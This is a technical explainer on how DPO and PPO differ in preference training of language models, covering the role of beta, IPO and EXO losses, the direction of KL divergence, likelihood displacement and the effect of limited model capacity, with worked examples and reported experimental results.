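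Whether DPO and PPO give the same result depends partly on which responses the preference dataset covers. If the dataset compares A with B but doesn't include C, the DPO loss determines the ratio of A's probability to B's but not the probability of C. A reward model still gives C a score, accurate or not, and PPO uses that score in training.

Real systems most clearly violate the condition on the model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that the derivation assumes a policy that can adjust the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A transformer has far too few parameters for that. When it cannot express the reward behind the labels, DPO finds the closest reward it can express, giving more weight to frequent comparisons. The result therefore depends on which pairs the dataset contains, even with unlimited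 labels. PPO instead maximises the objective itself within the model's limits, so the two methods can train the same network to different policies.

Full optimisation means that the DPO loss, the reward model's loss and the PPO objective all reach their best values. Real runs stop earlier, and two methods that approach the same optimum by different routes will usually stop at different points.

### What β controls

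In the objective that DPO and PPO share, β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The DPO loss uses β only to multiply the log-ratios, and its effect there depends on the preference labels.

Suppose many people label the same pair and 70% of them favour one response. Wills and colleagues show that the best fit sets the margin to the log-odds of the labels, which is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The margin is β times the gap between the two log-ratios, so the gap is 0.847/β. If the reference model found both responses equally likely, a model trained with β = 1 gives them 70% and 30%, matching the labellers' split. With β = 0.1, the gap is 8.5 and the favoured response gets 99.98%. In this situation, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as intended.

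If every label agrees, the loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−β · gap)), which falls as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum, so the best gap is infinite for every β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raise this as their main objection to DPO, and their condition of finite rewards excludes this case.

The labels for a pair are often unanimous because many datasets contain only one. Even with three labels, all three agree 52% of the time when 80% of people favour one response. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, every optimum of the DPO loss has infinite gaps. They write that β can limit the speed of training but "cannot alter the final destination". A real model shares its parameters across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit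 a gap. Fisch and colleagues argue, however, that models with billions of parameters have enough capacity to fit each pair separately.

A reward model has the same problem in principle, since its loss also favours infinite gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that PPO suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The penalty can then keep the log-ratio gap finite too, so a reward gap of 3 leads to a log-ratio gap of 3/β. DPO lacks this safeguard because it has no separate reward model to regularise.

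Early stopping is what usually keeps a DPO model's gaps finite, and β has a second effect there. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it slows training down. Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops moving the model once its gradient with respect to the gap falls below some threshold c. The gap at that point is

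(1/β) · log(β/c − 1).

If β is below 2c, training never gets going. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6c and shrinks again beyond that.

Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. At the smallest values of β, the model barely moved. Its KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token with β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 with β = 0.01. The estimated threshold was about 0.0006, so the usual β of 0.1 is far above the peak. In that range, a larger β still keeps the model closer to the reference, and the formula gives a gap of 51 at β = 0.1 and 13 at β = 0.5. The reversal therefore mainly affects people who choose a very small β hoping for a large change. Optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient, partly hide the effect.

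These findings qualify the claim in Lambert's chapter that β explicitly sets the KL distance of a DPO model because training goes directly to the solution. The claim holds when each pair has mixed labels and training runs to completion. With one label per pair, the distance also depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training.

The loss doesn't reliably show how far the model has moved from the reference model, because it depends only on the product of β and the gap. A loss of 0.47 can mean a gap of 5 at β = 0.1 or a gap of 50 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences from the reference model differed several-fold.

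### IPO and other finite targets

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gaps to how DPO and PPO value preferences. They write a general objective that maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus the usual KL penalty, where p is the probability that a labeller prefers the model's response to one from the policy that produced the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Under Bradley-Terry, the standard objective corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, which has no upper limit. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 91%, and reaching 100% adds an infinite amount, which no penalty can outweigh.

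Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. The model then maximises its plain win rate, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some force. The loss on a preference pair becomes

L = (gap − 1/(2β))²,

where the gap is again the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For the worked pair, with a gap of 5 and β = 0.1, the target is also 5. The IPO loss is zero and the pair has no further effect, while DPO would continue to widen the gap with a weight of 0.38. Beyond 5, IPO pulls the gap back.

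The next table gives the best gap for a single pair of responses under each loss.

| Labels for the favoured response | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 22 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 | 0.50 |

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and every label favours the same one, IPO trains the model to give that response 99.3% of the pair's combined probability at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. The same β has quite different strengths in the DPO and IPO losses, so a value that works well for one doesn't indicate what will work for the other.

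Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on small artificial problems. One problem had 1,000 equally good responses and 1,000 comparisons with random outcomes, so the right answer was to stay at the uniform reference policy. With a small β, neither method stayed there. As β grew, IPO came close to the uniform policy, while DPO still concentrated on responses that had won by chance. The experiment isolates the problem well, but it involves no shared parameters and no language, and the paper leaves tests on language models to later work.

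With one label per pair, IPO trains the model toward the same gap for every pair, whether the chosen response was far better or only slightly better. Conservative DPO, another loss in Kruzhilov's comparison, has the same weakness. It assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, which makes the best gap log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, or about 22 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

Fisch and colleagues reintroduce the reward model to set a separate target for each pair. They train the language model so that the difference between its implicit rewards for the two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores, using squared error as the loss. The reward model scores the dataset only once, before training, and the language model still doesn't have to generate responses during training. They prove that this method has the same optimum as the shared objective over a sufficiently diverse set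 of responses. In their experiments, it performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data was unbiased and better when the data was biased, particularly in a cautious version that trains against several reward models at once.

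## Which direction of KL each method reduces towards the target

DPO and PPO can approach the same target policy π* differently. PPO reduces the reverse KL from the trained model π to the target, KL(π‖π*). DPO is often said to reduce the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), but the proof of this covers a more general loss than the one developers use.

### Why PPO follows the reverse KL

By the identity in the proof of the formula for π*, the shared objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*) for any policy, including one from a network that cannot represent π*. Raising the objective by 0.1 therefore lowers the reverse KL by 0.1/β, which is 1 nat at β = 0.1. The gradient is

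∇KL(π‖π*) = −(1/β) · E[(r − β log(π/π_ref)) · ∇log π].

The term multiplying ∇log π is the total reward that PPO gives a response, which is the reward model's score minus the summed log-ratios. PPO samples from the current model, so its basic policy gradient is the direction of steepest descent on the reverse KL, and computing it doesn't require π* or Z. Clipping, reused batches and errors in the value network make real updates deviate from this direction.

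### The argument that DPO follows the forward KL

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, connect DPO to the forward KL through a loss on many responses. For each prompt, the reference model writes K responses and a reward model scores them. The scores give each response a target share w, and the probability ratios u = π/π_ref give it a model share q:

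w_i = exp(r_i/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β_r)

q_i = u_i^β_π / Σ_j u_j^β_π

The loss is the average of −Σ w_i log q_i, and the constants β_r and β_π multiply to β. This becomes the ordinary DPO loss when K = 2, β_π = β, and the chosen response gets the whole target share.

The theorem shows that, as K grows without bound, the loss in the simplest case (β_π = 1 and β_r = β) has the same gradient as KL(π*‖π) for any model parameters. The responses come from the reference model, but weighting each by exp(r/β)/Z, as w does, turns an average over the reference model into an average over π*. The loss is then the average of −log π over the target's responses, which is the forward KL plus a constant.

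DPO itself uses β_π = β and β_r = 1. The theorem still applies, but it gives a forward KL between flattened versions of the two policies. The model's version is proportional to π^β · π_ref^(1−β), and the target's to π_ref · exp(r). Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and training moves them to 0.98 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, the flattened model gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The loss therefore depends on this mild imbalance, whereas KL(π*‖π) would depend on the second response being nearly missing. This weakens the pressure to cover every good response, which is the usual reason for caring about the forward direction.

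### When the two directions part

The direction matters only if the model cannot represent π* or training stops before reaching it. Ji and colleagues illustrate the first case by fitting a one-peaked model to a target with several peaks, much like the bell curves described earlier.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a prompt asks for a city and its country, and the target has two peaks, "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy". A very limited model chooses the city and the country independently, so it can form only one peak.

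| Response | Target | Best forward KL fit | Best reverse KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 59% | 36% | 96% |
| Rome, Italy | 39% | 16% | 0.04% |
| Paris, Italy | 1% | 24% | 1.9% |
| Rome, France | 1% | 24% | 1.9% |

The forward fit matches the overall frequency of each word but gives a wrong answer about half the time. The reverse fit is nearly always correct but leaves out Rome. Ji and colleagues prefer the reverse direction because a user sees individual answers, and a model that covers everything may produce many bad ones.

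A real language model bases its choice of country on the city that precedes it, so it would fit this target perfectly. Ji and colleagues argue that language models face a similar limit, citing a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that models generating one token at a time cannot represent every distribution defined by a scoring function. The proof shows that some targets cannot be represented, but not that the targets in preference training are among them or that the misfit would be large.

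### EXO and its results

Ji and colleagues' method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), reverses the direction of the KL divergence and minimises Σ q_i log(q_i/w_i). As K grows, with β_π = 1, the gradient of this loss points in the same direction as the shared objective's. EXO therefore aims to update the policy in the same direction as PPO, using responses from the reference model and no reinforcement learning. For labelled pairs, the target shares are 1 − ε for the chosen response and ε for the rejected one, because a share of zero would make the loss infinite.

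In a controlled test, GPT-2 Large learned to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. EXO earned more reward than DPO and PPO at the same KL from the SFT model. The many-response form of DPO improved on ordinary DPO with four responses per prompt but got worse with eight. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that the forward KL tends to spread probability too widely. This result is their most direct evidence because the many-response form uses the loss that the theorem describes.

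They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Reddit summaries and on helpful dialogue. GPT-4 compared the trained model's outputs with those of the SFT model and with the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries: win rate against SFT | Summaries: against chosen | Dialogue: against SFT | Dialogue: against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
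| EXO on pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 52.0% |
| DPO with reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |
| EXO with reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |

The direction of KL does not explain all the results in the table, although EXO leads DPO by a large margin. PPO and EXO both aim to reduce the reverse KL, yet EXO with a reward model beats PPO by 8 to 17 points. DPO with a reward model also beats PPO by 9 points on dialogue when both are compared with the SFT model. How well each method optimises its objective seems to matter about as much as the direction.

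On a larger model, ChatGLM2-6B, EXO with a reward model beat its closest competitor by 10 points according to GPT-4 and by 5 according to human judges.

### From many responses to one labelled pair

The theorem requires an unlimited number of scored responses per prompt, while DPO usually has two responses and one preference label. Of the probability the model assigns to the pair, the chosen response's share is σ(m), where m is the margin between the implicit rewards. The model can match any target share by adjusting m, so it never has to choose between covering two peaks and picking one within a pair. Reversing the KL changes only how strongly training moves each margin. The table gives the size of the push towards the chosen response, with ε = 0.01 where labels are smoothed.

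| Margin | DPO | DPO with smoothed labels | EXO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's gradient is largest on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, while EXO's is close to zero on them. EXO's behavior is the nearest equivalent of mode-seeking at the level of pairs, and the difference can change the result when pairs require conflicting changes to the same parameters.

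The table also shows two other differences between EXO and the DPO baseline in the experiments. EXO's push is more than twice as strong at the start, which acts partly like a higher learning rate. EXO's target margin is also finite (m = 4.6), whereas ordinary DPO widens the margin indefinitely. Comparing EXO with DPO on smoothed labels would have separated the effect of the KL direction from the effect of smoothing.

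EXO's pair loss also has a different optimum from DPO's when labellers disagree. If a fraction p of them favour one response, the best margin is (2p − 1) · log((1 − ε)/ε), which grows linearly with p, as in IPO. With 70% agreement and ε = 0.01, that margin is 1.84 and implies an 86% preference. With ε = 0.001 it implies 94%, whereas DPO recovers the 70% exactly. So EXO on pairs does not reach the Bradley-Terry target that its many-response version approaches.

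Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) later found little benefit in quality from EXO's pair loss in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on a related dialogue dataset, using the same SFT model and settings for every method. EXO's pair loss won 49.5% of comparisons with the chosen responses and DPO won 48.5%. In comparisons with the SFT model, they won 70.5% and 71.5%. All the win rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons and a standard error of 3.5 points, so these differences are too small to separate the two methods. EXO's outputs were less varied, with an entropy of 2.32 to DPO's 2.80. This suggests that reversing the KL on pairs can reduce diversity without improving quality.

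Limited model capacity can still harm DPO on pairs. Gopalan and colleagues call the frequency-weighted fit that DPO then finds a reverse KL projection, but it is a forward KL in the sense used here because the labellers' fixed preference probabilities are its first argument. This KL compares probabilities within pairs rather than whole distributions over responses. The fitted policy can rank responses in the wrong order or earn less average reward than the reference model. Exactly maximising the shared objective cannot lower the average reward below the reference model's, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, where the penalty is zero.

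### Cal-DPO's attempt to bound the reverse KL

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, accept that DPO follows the forward KL and add a term meant to bring it closer to PPO. The term is the squared difference between a response's log-ratio and r/β, where r is the response's reward. With only labelled pairs, they set the reward to ½ for the chosen response and −½ for the rejected one, so at β = 0.1 the log-ratio targets are +5 and −5. "Calibrated" in the method's name refers to the scale of the implicit reward, not to whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

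Their first theorem resembles Ji and colleagues' result. As the number of responses grows, the part of the loss that comes from DPO approaches the forward KL. Its gradient gives response i a weight of w_i − q_i, up to scale, so it lowers the probability of responses that have more than their target share. Plain weighted fine-tuning also follows the forward KL, but it only raises the probabilities of sampled responses. Xiao and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues, who found that DPO's downward push on probabilities makes it mode-seeking in practice. That finding is hard to reconcile with a simple description of DPO as mass-covering.

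The second theorem states that the full Cal-DPO loss is an upper bound on KL(π‖π*), and that minimising it therefore also controls the reverse KL. This bound does not always hold. Suppose there are only two possible responses, both with a reward of zero, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The target is then the reference model itself. If the trained model gives each response a probability of 0.5, the reverse KL is 2.76, but the Cal-DPO loss is only 1.20. The loss averages over the reference model's responses, so it gives almost no weight to the rare response, while the reverse KL averages over the trained model's responses and gives it a weight of one half.

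Cal-DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 21.8% with DPO to 34.9%. On dialogue, it raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the chosen responses from 59.4% to 64.6%. Its added term fixes a target for each response separately as well as for the gap, so these gains are not evidence about the direction of KL. DPO's 59.4% win rate on dialogue compares with 37% in Ji and colleagues' experiment and 48.5% in Kim and colleagues', all with Pythia-2.8B. The data and judging differ somewhat, but the spread of 22 points is larger than EXO's 14-point advantage on the same measure.

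### Choosing the divergence to the target

Other methods keep π* fixed and let the developer choose how to measure the policy's distance from it. f-DPO instead changes the penalty, which changes π* itself.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derive one gradient for the whole family of f-divergences:

∇D_f(π, π*) = E[f′(π/π*) · ∇log π],

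where the average runs over the trained model's responses. Their method, f-DPG, works like reinforcement learning with −f′(π/π*) as the reward. The table shows this reward after subtracting a constant so that it is zero when the two probabilities agree. Go and colleagues' version of JSD omits the usual factor of ½.

| Divergence to the target | π* gives the response 1/1,000 of π's probability | π* gives it 1,000 times π's probability |
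|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1.0 | +999 |
| Reverse KL | −6.9 | +6.9 |
| JSD | −0.7 | +6.2 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | +0.5 |

With the forward KL, one rare sample can dominate a batch. With the reverse KL, the strong negative reward drives the model away from responses that are unlikely under the target. JSD limits the negative reward and dampens the positive one.

Go and colleagues tested these four choices mostly on GPT-2 models, with tasks such as writing with positive sentiment or including a given word. In the sentiment task, the target was π* at β = 0.1. Reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text, and it reduced only the reverse KL divergence. The other three choices reduced all four divergences, and JSD did best overall. When the task was to include a given word, forward KL did worse than every alternative, even when measured by forward KL. In the tasks where they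 compared alignment and diversity, no other choice beat JSD on both.

Another experiment tested whether limited capacity explains these differences, using a target that a network of the same architecture could represent exactly. Reverse KL lost variety early in training but later recovered and covered the rest of the target. Forward KL still lagged considerably, with noisy rewards. Limited capacity may therefore explain why a model stays collapsed under reverse KL, but it does not explain the weakness of forward KL. The ranking also held in the sentiment task as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

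This makes limited capacity a doubtful general explanation for large models, where noisy gradients and early stopping can also keep a model from its target. However, the tests used models much smaller than current ones, and the forward KL result does not transfer directly to DPO. Go and colleagues estimate the forward KL from the trained model's own samples, which produces the reward of 999. DPO trains on a fixed dataset and never uses that reward.

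*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends EXO's approach to any f-divergence, with DPO and EXO as special cases. The paper uses "forward" and "reverse" the other way round. For labelled pairs, the method replaces the unknown target shares with 1 − ε and ε, as EXO does. The best results came from an α-divergence with α = 0.1, which is close to EXO's end of the range. On dialogue, it won 56% of comparisons with the chosen responses, while EXO won 51% and DPO won 37%.

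Han and colleagues took those baselines from Ji and colleagues rather than retraining them, and copied one EXO win rate on summaries as 84.5% instead of 88.5%. With the correct figure, EXO beats f-PO's 87.5% on that measure. On larger models, they combined f-PO with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. The combination beat SimPO alone by an average of 1.4 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Because the loss has no reference model, this gain is weak evidence about the best way to approach π*.

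In Kim and colleagues' comparison, f-PO with JSD beat the chosen responses 54.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, but its entropy was lower, at 2.53. They object that f-PO's proof assumes unlimited samples and the true reward, so its pairwise version is not guaranteed to have π* as its optimum.

Bregman preference optimization (BPO) matches the model's odds between two responses to the odds implied by the labels. Every version of BPO has the same optimum as DPO if the model is flexible enough. The versions differ only in how much weight each pair gets during training, yet their win rates against the chosen responses ranged from 48.5% to 57.0%. The best version's entropy, 3.01, was also higher than DPO's. In this experiment, reweighting the pairs improved both quality and variety without changing the target.

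## What happens to responses the preference data does not cover

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so a model can shift probability from both to other responses without changing the loss.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The preference data compares only A and B, 70% of the labels favour A, and β = 1. The best fit makes A 7/3 times as likely as B. The policies (0.63, 0.27, 0.10) and (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) both have this ratio, so both have a DPO loss of 0.61. However, the reverse KL from the reference model is 0.07 nats for the first policy and 1.77 nats for the second.

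PPO treats these two policies differently because it trains on whatever the current model produces. Under the second policy, nine samples in ten are C, and each receives a score from the reward model and a penalty of log 9, or 2.2. The second policy is PPO's optimum only if the reward model scores C about 4.1 higher than A. In a DPO run, the probability of C depends on how the network happens to generalise from A and B.

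### Which solutions each method allows

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. If a reward model fits the data as well as possible, every policy that maximises the shared objective with that reward model also minimises the DPO loss. The policy's implicit reward differs from the reward model's score only by a constant for each prompt, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum.

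To show that DPO also allows other solutions, they give an example with three responses and a single preference pair, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss here is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the probabilities the policy gives y₁ and y₂. The loss is at its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not, even if y₃ has almost all the probability. PPO can't produce such a policy because its target policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of y₃ is zero.

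A real language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero. If every reference probability is positive and the reward model can give any score to any response, DPO and PPO have the same set of solutions. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss defines an implicit reward that fits the data equally well, and PPO with that reward would return the same policy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PPO rules out bad solutions for real language models, where the practical difference is which solution each method finds.

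Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the example also relies on unanimous labels, which imply infinite rewards. They prove that even with bounded rewards, DPO needs a stronger condition than PPO to reach the optimum. This condition, "global coverage", means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than some fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. Methods like PPO need this only for policies within a limited reverse KL of the reference, since the penalty keeps the trained model in that region. Without global coverage, a DPO-trained model can have an infinite reverse KL. With a softmax, the reverse KL is finite but can still be very large. For example, moving all the probability to a response with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives 69 nats.

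Fisch and colleagues show that DPO's objective allows a policy to put nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset, even when the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. In the setting of their result on infinite gaps, the loss approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, provided that each chosen response keeps some probability.

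Xu and colleagues also tested small neural networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference data covered only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO still gave them low probability and found the best response to each prompt.

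They credit the KL penalty for PPO's success, but doubling a response's probability adds only 0.7β to its penalty. The reward model's ranking probably matters as well. If the reference model gives the best response a probability of one in eight and β = 0.1, PPO's target raises another response's probability only if its score is within 0.21 of the best one's. An overrated response therefore does no harm if the reward model still scores the best response more than 0.21 higher.

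Song and colleagues tested the role of the penalty more directly by adding it to DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh samples from the model to penalise its reverse KL from the reference model. In summarising Reddit posts, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the reference model.

### Likelihood displacement

The earlier example pair had log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 have the same gap and therefore the same loss. But at −10, the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model, and the probability it lost has moved to other responses.

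During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) found a large drop when they trained Pythia-410M on a dialogue dataset. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 and that of rejected responses by 26.4, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. IPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by only about 1.

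Researchers had earlier attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. Razin and colleagues found it even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. In each run, they used a different prompt to ask the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the table shows averages over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Lowest probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
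|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other spellings of Sure |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, other spellings of No |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, other spellings of No |

The first case is harmless because the tokens that gained probability mean the same as the chosen token. In the other cases, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

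The cause is how the model computes token probabilities. It has a vector for each token and scores the token by the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (−1, −1). Moving the state by that amount changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both. Real training also changes the token vectors, but Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability tends to fall more when its vector is more closely aligned with the rejected token's.

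Fisch and colleagues find a similar effect in a simple model that picks each word independently. If its vocabulary is five equally likely words and "the cat sat down" is preferred over "the cat sat up", training raises the probability of "down" and lowers that of "up", the only words that differ. The preferred sentence's probability first rises from 0.16% to about 0.22%. By the time "down" is 20 times as likely as "cat", the sentence's probability has fallen to 0.007%, and "down down down down" has a probability of 57%. Fisch and colleagues note that pairs of similar responses degrade fastest, so stopping early enough to protect them can leave pairs with more distinct responses undertrained.

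For full-length responses, Razin and colleagues score the similarity of each pair using the model's internal states. They sum the states along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, with scores that differed between groups. Chosen responses lost more probability in the groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

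A fall in the probability of chosen responses can also be desirable. If a dataset compares only mediocre summaries, training should make both summaries in each pair less likely. Song and colleagues show that DPO can shift probability to better responses outside the dataset this way, if the model generalises well from the pairs it has seen. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, because DPO has worked well there.

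### How displacement can undo safety training

Razin and colleagues found a harmful case when they used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a separate model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals.

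DPO training intended to increase refusals reduced them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on test prompts. When DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, both became less likely, and answers that complied with the request became more likely. The models had generated the responses in the preference pairs themselves, so a mismatch between the dataset and the starting model doesn't explain the failure. But the dataset stayed fixed, so the new harmful answers were never added to the training data. In PPO, these answers would appear in the samples as they became more common, and a reward model that recognised them could penalise them.

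Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding a loss term that raises the probability of chosen responses also prevented it, but worked less well overall. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results to keeping 5%, but above 15% the refusal rate fell again.

### When the models are too limited

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case where DPO makes a model worse even with unlimited labels, perfect optimisation and a reference model that gives each of three responses a probability of one third. The rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so the model cannot make A more likely without making B less likely.

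If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the probability of A because A is usually preferred to C. This lowers the probability of B, the best response. The table gives the exact optima for β = 1.

| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
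| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| PPO with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

PPO does better because the mix of comparisons doesn't affect its search for the best policy. However, the example assumes that the reward model is accurate. With unlimited data, even rare comparisons with B are enough to learn B's reward, but with a small dataset the reward model could be inaccurate for B too.

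Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward. The method allows only adjustments that leave the best policy approximately the same, so the loss can fit the labels without distorting the policy. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with other offline methods but not with PPO, so these results don't show whether it closes the gap between DPO and PPO.

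In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judge the final policy by the objective that both methods share, calculated with the true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the target** | DPO and PPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
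| **Policy cannot represent the target** | PPO is at least as good | either can win |

When the reward model is too limited, PPO optimises the wrong reward, while DPO avoids this by fitting the policy directly. If both the reward model and the policy are too limited, the result depends on which has learned the better reward. PPO and DPO perform equally well if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy. In that case, online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current model's responses during training, can outperform both. If only the policy is limited, online DPO can fall short of PPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the shared objective.

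Real systems can have either limitation. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task, so its larger size does not necessarily favour DPO. A reward model only scores finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token according to what could follow it. Suppose a response that starts with one token earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance under the reference model, and a response that starts with another always earns 0.5. Both average 0.5, but the first token gives the policy a chance to favour an ending worth 1. At β = 0.1, the target policy therefore multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by about 74, and the policy has to encode this preference before it has written the ending.

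Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a model of 774 million parameters, tested these predictions on a safety dataset. PPO-style training did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and training used the true reward. Online DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen, and also when both models were restricted. These results support the theory on a small scale, but they provide weaker evidence about ordinary DPO, which trains on fixed pairs.

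### Learning from few comparisons

Shi and colleagues also compare how much data each method needs when neither model is too limited. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the part of the reward to be learned depends on only k of d features. A reward model's error can therefore shrink roughly as (k log d)/n for n comparisons. DPO's error shrinks only as d/n, because its policy also depends on what the reference model might write next, which can involve all the features. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is 69, so the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

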